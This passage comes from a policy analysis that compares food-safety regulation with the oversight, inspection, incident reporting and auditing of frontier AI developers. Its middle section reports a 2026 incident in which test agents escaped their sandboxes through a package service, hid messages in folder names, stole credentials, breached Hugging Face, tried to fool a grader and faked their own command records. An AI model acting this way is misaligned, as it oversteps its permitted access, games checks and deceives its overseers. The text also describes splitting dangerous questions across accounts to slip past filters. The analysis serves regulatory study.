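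| Monitoring | Temperature log | Repeated evaluations and a watch on how customers use the model |
| Corrective action | Divert or discard the milk | Add safeguards, delay the release or pause development |
| Verification | Check the instruments, logs and samples | Internal review and outside testing |
| Records | Logs that inspectors can read | Test results and release decisions, mostly private |

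The items in the first column would work for an AI company with little change. The last item has the weakest equivalent in AI today, and fixing that would take a regulator less new science than fixing the others. An inspector with only a chat window has to judge the model by its replies, while one who could read the logs would see when a filter failed and whether anybody objected to a release.

A useful plan would be more detailed than a list of risks and thresholds. For a filter meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, for example, the developer could set a minimum share of a secret set of dangerous requests that the filter must block, and a maximum time the service may run without a working filter. The developer would rerun the test after every update and log any time the filter stopped working. If the share fell below the minimum, it would return to the previous version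 and read the conversations from the meantime. Outside specialists would regularly try to get past the filter, and the developer would record what they found and when it made repairs. An inspector could check all of this without knowing how to train a model.

A hazard plan suits software that changes often. A dairy doesn't ask the FDA's permission to buy a new pump, but it should consider whether the pump creates a new hazard. A developer could likewise change a system prompt without prior approval, as long as it reran the tests and kept the results. The regulator would check afterwards that it had done both.

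HACCP also ties each plan to one production line. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three North American plants, and each has its own plan because the plants differ. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) says that there is "no perfect analogue" for AI among other regulated industries, but it also argues that many of the risks come from what a particular system does in a particular setting, and that the abilities of the underlying model do not reveal them. By that argument, a hospital's chatbot and a bank's chatbot might need different plans even if both run on the same model. Under a similar supplier rule, the hospital could check that the model's developer controls the general hazards and then control the medical ones itself, but only if the developer shared some of its evidence.

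### Where the match fails

A hazard analysis depends on knowing the hazards. Food companies judge them from experience, illness statistics and published research, and the germs that might be in raw milk have long been known. The 1997 guidelines warn that if the analysis misses a hazard, the plan will fail however well people follow it. They also let companies leave out hazards that are not reasonably likely. If an AI developer left out everything improbable, it would leave out the disasters its safety framework mostly covers.

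The table's match between a critical limit and a capability threshold is also weaker than it looks. Developers use a capability threshold to judge how dangerous a model is without safeguards, so it is closer to a count of the bacteria in raw milk than to a pasteurisation temperature, which shows whether the dairy's control worked. The equivalent of 72°C would be a number showing that the safeguards are strong enough, which developers find hard to supply.

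Dairies also have a dependable physical process. Heating milk enough for long enough kills the germs, and the same treatment will still work next year. In the space programme, radiation often did this job, and IFT's article says that the programme excluded foods that had no adequate control point. AI developers have no equally dependable method. Training can make a model refuse dangerous requests, and filters can catch some that get through, but the model may still contain the knowledge and a determined user may still get it out. A regulator that copied NASA strictly would keep a model off the market if it had a serious hazard and no reliable control. This rule would be hard to apply because the regulator would have to set a numerical threshold for "reliable", and developers would dispute it.

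Corrective action is also simpler in food. A dairy discards milk that it didn't heat enough. An AI developer that pauses a release still has the model, and its staff may still use it. Its framework may also be only a voluntary promise that it wrote itself, in which case it can raise the threshold when a model gets close. The FDA leaves food companies a lot of choice, but a dairy that lowered its heating temperature to save money would have to defend the decision to an inspector who can draw on decades of research.

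Hazard plans can still be useful for AI because they can show whether a company does what it says it does, but they can't show that doing it is enough.

### Is a sandwich more regulated than AI?

In September 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an audience at the CogX festival that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Fortune, 2023). He was arguing that governments needed to act before unsafe AI caused havoc.

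In the United States, a factory that sells packaged sandwiches to shops generally needs a written hazard plan. A sandwich shop is exempt, and state or local health inspectors check it instead. They typically look at whether the fridge is cold enough, whether staff wash their hands, whether raw meat touches ready-to-eat food, and whether there are mice. They can order a filthy shop to close. Other countries require more of small businesses. Penn State Extension notes that after an international committee issued HACCP guidelines in 2003, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan required food businesses to have their own hazard plans.

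A shop can sell a new sandwich without an inspector testing it first, just as a company could release a chatbot without prior approval in 2023. Russell also asked his listeners whether they would board an untested plane. That comparison points to a different kind of regulator, because aviation authorities certify a design before airlines can fly passengers in it.

Russell's remark was right about routine inspection in 2023. No American official visited AI developers to see whether they followed a safety plan, and no federal law required them to have one. Since then, California has begun requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, the European Union has adopted an AI law, and the US government has started testing some models before release if their developers agree. In June 2026 it also used export controls to stop the public from using two of Anthropic's models. But no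 US official has a routine right to inspect an AI company unannounced, as American health inspectors can do at a sandwich shop.

### How often the inspectors come

A right to inspect does little good unless the regulator uses it, and the FDA has a poor record of inspecting food sites. The 2011 Act requires it to inspect high-risk domestic sites at least once every three years and others at least once every five. HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, found that the agency had missed the deadline for 26 per cent of the high-risk sites and 34 per cent of the others. The pandemic explains part of this, but the FDA had still missed 21 per cent of the lower-risk sites when the inspector general allowed an extra year for them.

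| Measure | Legal or estimated need | What the FDA did |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk domestic inspections per year | About 7,000 | 4,326 on average |
| Other domestic inspections per year | About 11,000 | 5,913 on average |
| Foreign inspections per year | 19,200 | 917 on average, fiscal 2018 to 2023 |
| Return visit after a serious violation | Within six months | Missed in 91 per cent of cases |

The domestic figures and the six-month standard come from HHS OIG, and the foreign figures from GAO. In 2023 the FDA inspected 13.5 per cent of domestic sites. At that rate, it would inspect each site about once every seven years on average.

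Problems found at inspections were not always fixed. At one site in Florida, inspectors found *Listeria*, a germ that can be deadly, after the FDA had found it at the three previous inspections. The FDA's own figures for follow-up are much better than the inspector general's. GAO reports that in fiscal 2023 the agency reviewed 98 per cent of violations that had led to enforcement action, against a target of 80 per cent. Such a review evidently does not always include another inspection.

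The total number of inspections also overstates the agency's work. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted towards its targets were attempts the inspector could not complete, often because the site was closed that day or had gone out of business. GAO's *Food Safety* (2025), which tracks what the FDA has done since the audit, acknowledges that by June 2026 the agency had new procedures to prevent wasted trips. But HHS OIG still lists all four of its own recommendations as unimplemented, including one on the same problem.

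Foreign inspections are further behind. The 19,200 target may be unrealistic, as FDA officials say. In 2023 the agency calculated that 4,695 a year would be enough alongside its other checks, but it did not send that analysis to Congress. The most it has done in a year is 1,727. Waldman and Roberts (2025) found in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* that inspections had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic. About two dozen current and former officials blamed staff cuts. The 2025 layoffs spared the inspectors but removed many of the people who arranged their travel, so inspectors had to book their own flights.

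Counts for 2025 vary with the period and the type of inspection. HealthDay's *Summer’s Produce Outbreaks Expose Gaps In FDA Oversight Of Imported Food* (2026) gives 1,024, and Boston 25 News' *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* gives 1,140 for the fiscal year. Both are about 5 to 6 per cent of the target.

In the summer of 2026 a parasite that the FDA traced to lettuce from Mexico made 12,883 people ill in 21 US states. The agency had last inspected the company's Mexican operation seven years earlier. The evidence doesn't show that the missed inspections caused the outbreak. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026) reports that the 2019 inspection found no violations, and that Mexican officials dispute that the lettuce was the source. The FDA also tests food at the border and checks importers' records,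 while companies run their own checks and hire private auditors. Still, nobody from the agency was in a position to notice if conditions had worsened since 2019.

Money is a large part of the problem. A foreign inspection costs the FDA about $38,700, so CBS News calculates that meeting the legal target would cost about $743 million a year, more than a tenth of the agency's budget. The FDA had 432 food investigators in July 2024, nearly a quarter of whom were already eligible to retire, and training a new one takes about two years. Investigators also leave routine inspections to respond to outbreaks. The administration has tried one-day inspections to do more with the same staff, though former officials say documenting a serious problem can take a week or more. CBS News' *FDA making plans to end its routine food safety inspections, sources say* describes a plan to leave the routine work to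 state and local authorities.

An AI inspectorate would have a much smaller workload than the FDA, which has about 460 food sites for each investigator, although states inspect some of them under contract. If ten companies trained frontier models, inspecting each one monthly would take 120 visits a year. At the FDA's price for a foreign food inspection, those visits would cost less than $5 million. Inspecting an AI company would surely cost more, but even at ten times the price, the total would be less than $50 million.

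Staffing would be the harder problem. The inspectorate would need people who can read a developer's test records critically, and the companies it inspects would want to hire the same people. A two-year training period is long in an industry that may release a new frontier model every 90 days, and a serious incident at one developer could pull the whole staff away from the others. If the law also covered every business that builds products on these models, the number of sites would grow quickly, and a backlog like the food inspectorate's would be more likely.

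Inspectors would also have to visit AI developers much more often than they visit food plants. A three-year gap between inspections is uncomfortable even at a cannery, which probably still makes much the same products at the end of it. A frontier developer with a 90-day product cycle could go through about twelve generations of models in that time. Such a company would need something closer to the US Department of Agriculture's arrangement for slaughterhouses, where inspectors are present whenever the plant is slaughtering.

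## Incident reports, investigations and recalls

Inspectors cannot catch everything, so product regulators also need to hear about harm after sale, trace it to a product and get that product out of use. A closed model is relatively easy to take out of use, but finding out what happened is much harder. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets, and for more than a week neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had done it.

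### How regulators hear about harm

The FDA runs a database of adverse events, which are injuries and other bad outcomes in people who took a drug. Doctors and patients can send in reports voluntarily. A drug company that learns of a serious side effect not mentioned on its label must report it within 15 days. One report proves little, because the patient may have fallen ill anyway, but if many doctors report the same rare liver failure in patients taking the same drug, FDA staff know to investigate it.

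The deadline for food is shorter. A registered company that finds its food is likely to make people seriously ill has 24 hours to tell the agency. The company does not have to report its own mistake if it caught the problem before passing the food to anyone else and then fixed or destroyed the food.

Incident reports, investigations and recalls depend on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it with the product and having a reason to report it. The AI Now Institute says that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers act as a second line of defence when drug review has not been rigorous enough, and it finds few equivalents for AI. A doctor has a duty to the patient, but an employer or bank that uses AI to judge people has much less reason to report the AI's mistakes. A person who loses a job or a loan may not know that a model was involved.

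The developer of a hosted model has one advantage over a drug company. If it keeps logs, it can count requests as well as failures and calculate a failure rate, whereas the FDA's database has no reliable count of the people who took each drug. But outsiders cannot search the developer's logs. A log also ends when the user closes the window, so it may contain dangerous advice without recording whether anybody followed it.

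In a food outbreak, investigators ask patients what they ate, compare the germs that made them ill, and follow invoices and lot codes back to a common supplier. This requires numbered batches and records of where they went. An AI agent's actions have no equivalent of a lot code. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack but could not say which model was behind them.

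### Taking a model out of use

Most product recalls are voluntary, although the company usually knows what the regulator could do if it refused. The FDA has been able to order food recalls since 2011. For most drugs, it can only ask the company to recall the product, go to court or withdraw the drug's approval. Even a prompt recall misses products that people have already consumed or forgotten they have.

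A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every user at once, which no food producer can do with its products. The export controls that cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 show that a government can quickly force such a withdrawal. But export controls limit who may receive a technology, so this case is poor evidence of how a regulator would handle a model that had injured its users.

Switching off a model does not undo its earlier effects, such as faulty code now running in a bank or other models trained on its answers. It also breaks every product that other companies have built on the model, so a regulator would sometimes do better to order a return to the previous version.

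Published weights cannot be recalled. The developer can take down the download page, but people who already have a copy can keep running it, change it and pass it on. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw models would have the same limit.

Finding every copy can be difficult even inside one company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company withdrew the research model that did most of the hacking, which only a few of its staff had ever used. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work on that family of models, and the company had locked away the weights. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that was still in light use. After a food recall, the recalling company contacts its customers to check that they removed the goods, and the FDA can check a sample of those customers itself. An inspector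 could make a similar check at an AI company by comparing the list of stored checkpoints with the list of running jobs.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes that should have kept them apart from each other and off the internet. The agents could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

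There had been warnings since May, when agents in training runs used Artifactory to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took that copy of Artifactory offline, blocked the weak points it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

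The next day agents found another way to leave messages, by writing them as folder names. They also got back onto the internet. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July another uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal their secret keys when they processed it. Agents then began running their own code on those servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

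Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, so it might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

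OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after making the connection but 24 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A reporting deadline that starts only when a company understands what has happened would not have shortened this delay.

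Other cases took longer to come out. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that in September Reuters tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also mentions a breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI agents. When the victim is a government, a late warning leaves its security staff unable to protect the public's records.

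### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour, and the two organisations published a 91-page analysis on 26 August (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). Goyal and colleagues call it the sole external investigation, although the security company CrowdStrike also worked on the response for OpenAI and its lawyers.

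Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the arrangement in unusual detail. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

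The three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but stayed for six, because the data they first received was incomplete. OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it searched for any agent that had used the main message board and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The new material led them to expand and revise the report substantially. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

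They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

The trouble began with a fault in the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected a second program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They tried to fool that program, and hacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

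Some agents also experimented with faking their own records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made a command appear to do something it had not done. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out better ones. Unlike the milk in a dairy, an AI agent may be able to alter the records an inspector relies on, so an AI inspector would need logs that the agents under test cannot access.

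The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of its analysis agents missed a large part of the data for an early chart, another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and a third failed to make clear that a code change at Hugging Face was malicious. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed it.

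Their main figures are probably sound. They looked for the agent that wrote each of 100 messages chosen at random from the board, and on that basis they believe the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Their account of why the agents acted as they did deserves less confidence, because it depends more on selections and summaries that another AI system made.

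### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

California is home to OpenAI and has required developers to report critical safety incidents since SB 53, its law on frontier models, took effect. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts only the following as critical safety incidents:

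- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of or changes to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

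Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from the breach, or damage close to $1 billion. The state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, gives as another reason that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is doubtful, because the exclusion appears only in the part about deception and covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym tests hacking. The exclusion fits another of KQED's examples better, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system. A lawyer could argue that the faked transcripts in July were deception of the developer outside any such test. But the lawyer would also have to establish that they showed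 a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and would probably fail.

The narrow definition was partly a political choice. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law before it passed. Mission Local adds that the law did not cover break-ins by Anthropic and Meta systems that were disclosed later either. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told the site that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

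Even if the breach had counted, the public might have learned little from the report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also points out that the emergency services office, which receives the reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

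After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. A reporting rule triggered by the same conduct would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the takeover of OpenAI's own Artifactory service that staff found on 5 July.

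That earlier takeover is the more useful one to report. With a 24-hour deadline, the state would have heard about it by 6 July, five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. With the current 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It is unclear whether anyone at the emergency services office would have known what to do with an early report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

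### What a regulator could have demanded

FDA inspectors can enter a factory, examine records and take samples to test, and refusing them entry is an offence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, can also issue subpoenas. It uses the aircraft maker's engineers in its investigations but writes the final report itself. METR and Redwood had none of these powers.

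| | What METR and Redwood had | What an investigator with such powers could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July | The May warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems as well |
| Records | Data that OpenAI collected for them | Direct access, including staff messages about the decision not to stop the June run |
| The model | No access to the main one | A copy to test under secure conditions |
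| Safeguards and repairs | Not covered | Evidence of what failed and whether the repairs work |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The investigator's own decision, within the law on trade secrets |

Being unable to test the model probably hampered the investigators most. OpenAI had encrypted it after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible containment, but it was like destroying a contaminated batch before the laboratory had taken a sample. With a sealed copy, the investigators could have repeated the test without the impossible tasks, or checked whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to trace bad behaviour to the training runs that encouraged it. METR accepts that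 this could take weeks or months.

The outside investigators did not examine the human decisions either, as they had agreed not to assess how OpenAI handled the incident. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so the public has mainly the company's own account of those decisions. An internal team noticed in May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages in early July.

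OpenAI's control over publication seems to have done less damage. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. It did limit them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report had more than a hundred. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. A reader commenting on the version posted on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if companies would not agree to it.

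The voluntary arrangement had advantages. The investigators were inside OpenAI eight days after the incident became public, and they describe its staff as forthcoming. Under subpoena, employees might have said less and brought lawyers. Legal powers would not have supplied the expertise or the computing. The six days of analysis used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free and which would pay for about ten foreign food inspections by the FDA.

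## What an audit of a closed model has to examine

METR and Redwood Research went into OpenAI with seven agreed questions about one attack. An auditor's job is broader because nobody knows in advance where the problems are. The most detailed account of that job is *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal. It covers only companies that develop closed models no more than a year behind the best available, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still calls the proposal's scope the most expansive in the literature.

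Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI before he founded his auditing institute, AVERI (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI does not intend to do most of the auditing itself, though Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for some pilot audits.

### Four kinds of risk

The proposal covers harms that an auditor could trace to something a company did or failed to do:

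- Intentional misuse, when someone uses a model for a cyberattack, a weapon, fraud or sexual images of children.
- Unintended behaviour, when a system does serious harm that neither its developer nor its users wanted, for example by deleting critical files or resisting human control.
- Information security failures, such as the theft of a model's weights or its customers' data.
- "Emergent social phenomena", the proposal's term for harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

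To check the list, Brundage and colleagues went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. They found that the list covered every incident except those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. This mildly supports the list, because they sorted the incidents themselves and a record of past incidents can't include harms that haven't happened yet. Brundage and colleagues also leave out slow changes across society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

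On one reading, California's and New York's laws on frontier models cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour in part, and social harms not at all. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws could therefore pass a company whose chatbot was making lonely users dependent on it.

For each kind of risk, the auditor verifies the company's claims and compares its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. Verifying claims isn't enough on its own, because a company could easily pass by claiming only that it had "thought about safety" before a release.

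### Models, computers and decisions

Under the proposal, an auditor examines the company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance. The systems include the filters, system prompts and login controls around each model, in every version the company runs.

Hardware matters mainly because training a large model uses a lot of it. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records of training, testing and serving customers add up to 70 million, 2 million are unaccounted for, equal to about 2,800 chips running all month. The chips may have been idle for those hours, or somebody may have trained a model that the auditor has not heard about. Checking these sums is called compute accounting, and it is difficult to do well.

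Governance means who decides what, with what information and under what pressure. No test of a model could have revealed whether the OpenAI staff who advised letting the June run continue knew about the warnings in May. Auditors also need to understand governance to judge how much to trust the other evidence, since a test report deserves less weight if its writer had two days to finish it before a launch.

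### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one.

An auditor may examine the wrong model, because besides its best-known product a developer has saved checkpoints, research models, previews for partners and custom versions for particular customers. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, so even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed them.

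The system may also change after the audit, which is called configuration drift. For example, an auditor might test a chatbot that has a strict filter on biology questions, and two weeks later, after complaints from students, an engineer might loosen the filter for paying users. The name and the weights are the same, but the finding no longer describes what those users get. Some drift comes from the need to save computing power. The proposal mentions providers that quietly swap in a weaker or compressed model when their service is overloaded.

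Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a filter that judges one conversation at a time may correctly pass five harmless-looking questions that one person has asked from five accounts, even though the answers together explain how to do something dangerous. Academic researchers demonstrated this technique before investigators found criminals using it. Likewise, OpenAI's sandboxes and its service for installing software each had a sensible purpose, but together they let the July agents out. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and condemn a model that behaves badly in isolation, even though strong controls around it keep the risk low.

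Finally, a company may require customers to log in, limit how fast they can send requests, and have staff watch for abuse, yet keep the model's weights on a poorly protected internal server. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

These arguments rest on examples. Nobody has measured how often partial audits mislead, and there have been too few audits of any kind to measure it. But each error is easy to make, and OpenAI's July incident alone provides examples of two of them.

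### The four AI Assurance Levels

People tend to believe that an audit rules out fraud. Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance, and they have struggled with this misunderstanding for years. The proposal would assign every audit a level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers know what the auditor took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Length and rough cost |
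|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, in several versions and with the filters on or off, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, with test logs, computing records and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Months at least; $1 million or more |
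| AAL-3, high | Any system or decision, including the weights, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tests for tampered chips, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

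The costs are loose estimates.

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but not a system that the company had failed to mention. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage among the first examples.

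At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, confirms that the model she tested is the one on sale, and asks staff how decisions are made in practice. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, though probably not a determined cover-up. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones.

The two higher levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, but the proposal calls AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. The hardest problem is showing that the company has left nothing out. Compute accounting could reveal a large secret training run, but not that an engineer had switched off a safety feature or that someone had carried the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, either of which could matter more.

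Secrecy is another obstacle, because the details that would convince a sceptical auditor are often the ones a rival or thief would most want. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but it takes far too much computation to use on a frontier system. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a testing method in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small, non-commercial models.

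At these levels an auditor's conclusion has to remain true from day to day, and the monitoring this requires is also immature. In January 2026 the authors guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They compare AAL-4 to inspections under arms control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

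### What the auditor would ask to see

The proposal's catalogue of evidence is long, and an auditor would need only part of it at the lower levels. The main items are:

- the model as customers get it, with every safeguard in place;
- a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to answer nearly any request, to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed;
- earlier checkpoints, and permission to train the model further, as some customers can;
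- the system prompts, the rules that route a request to one model or another, and summaries of the training data;
- the developer's own test results, with the prompts, scoring rules and raw outputs;
- logs from the live service and records of how the company used its chips;
- release checklists, approval emails, incident reports and the minutes of board meetings;
- interviews with safety staff, managers, executives and directors, and informal conversations with other employees;
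- complaints from users and warnings from outside researchers.

Auditors can check the documents and the interviews against each other. Minutes can show that the directors heard about a worrying test result before they approved a release, and an engineer can say whether anyone had time to explain it to them.

Much of this evidence may not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) finds that AI developers often regard record-keeping as slow and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. Nobody has set clear or enforceable rules on what they must write down, as regulators have in healthcare.

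A company may also refuse to hand something over. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor assume the worst if the company had no good reason to refuse, as financial auditors can. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a simpler penalty. Its assessors rate each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, and a 1 means they did not get enough access to judge. A 1 at any stage makes the overall rating a 1, which is worse than the rating for a company that gave enough access but fell short of industry expectations. This penalty is sensible because the companies with the most to hide would otherwise gain by refusing.

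### One claim, checked

Suppose a developer announces, "Our deployed model does not give meaningful help with a biological weapon." An auditor working at AAL-2 first has to settle what the words mean. She and the developer might agree that the model gives "meaningful help" if people with a biology degree but no laboratory training do better on a set of planning tasks with it than with a search engine. "Deployed" might cover the chat product, the API and a special version for a government agency.

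She then tests the helpful-only version. If even that version gave no useful help, the filters would hardly matter and she could move on quickly. But if its users clearly beat the search-engine group, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards, which determines most of her remaining work.

| What the auditor checks | Evidence | When the finding lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks measure the right thing? | Test design, and the views of outside biologists | Biologists find an easier route to a weapon |
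| What can the model do without safeguards? | Helpful-only version; the developer's own tests, partly repeated | The developer trains the model further or gives it new tools |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Attacks by specialists, including questions split over several accounts | Someone finds a reliable way past them |
| Do customers get the system she tested? | Settings and logs from the live service | Anyone changes the model, system prompt, filters or routing beyond agreed limits |
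| Are there other versions? | List of models, chip records, customer contracts | The developer makes a version with weaker safeguards |
| Did the company follow its own release rules? | Checklist, emails, board minutes, interviews with anyone who objected | The rules or the people in charge change |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Access records and trial break-ins | A real break-in, or a move to a new data centre |
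| What has happened since release? | Abuse reports, blocked accounts, incident files | A serious incident |

An auditor also has to check that the test tasks measure what they should. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group, warns that a test about germs may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. The questions should cover the steps in making one that experts consider hardest.

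Suppose the auditor signs a conclusion on 1 March. She writes that, in the versions and settings she lists, the model gave the test users no more help than a search engine did, and that specialists who attacked the filters for a stated number of hours did not get past them. She adds that she has no view on the government version because the developer refused her access to it. Her conclusion is weaker than the developer's announcement, which covered every deployed version and had no end date.

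On 9 March the developer connects the model to a paid database of scientific papers. The weights and filters are unchanged, but the model can now look up what it did not know, so the auditor's findings about its abilities and safeguards lapse that day. Her findings about the release decision and the security of the weights still stand. She can repeat the affected tests without restarting the whole audit, but nobody should quote the March conclusion as current until she does.

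### Keeping a finding current

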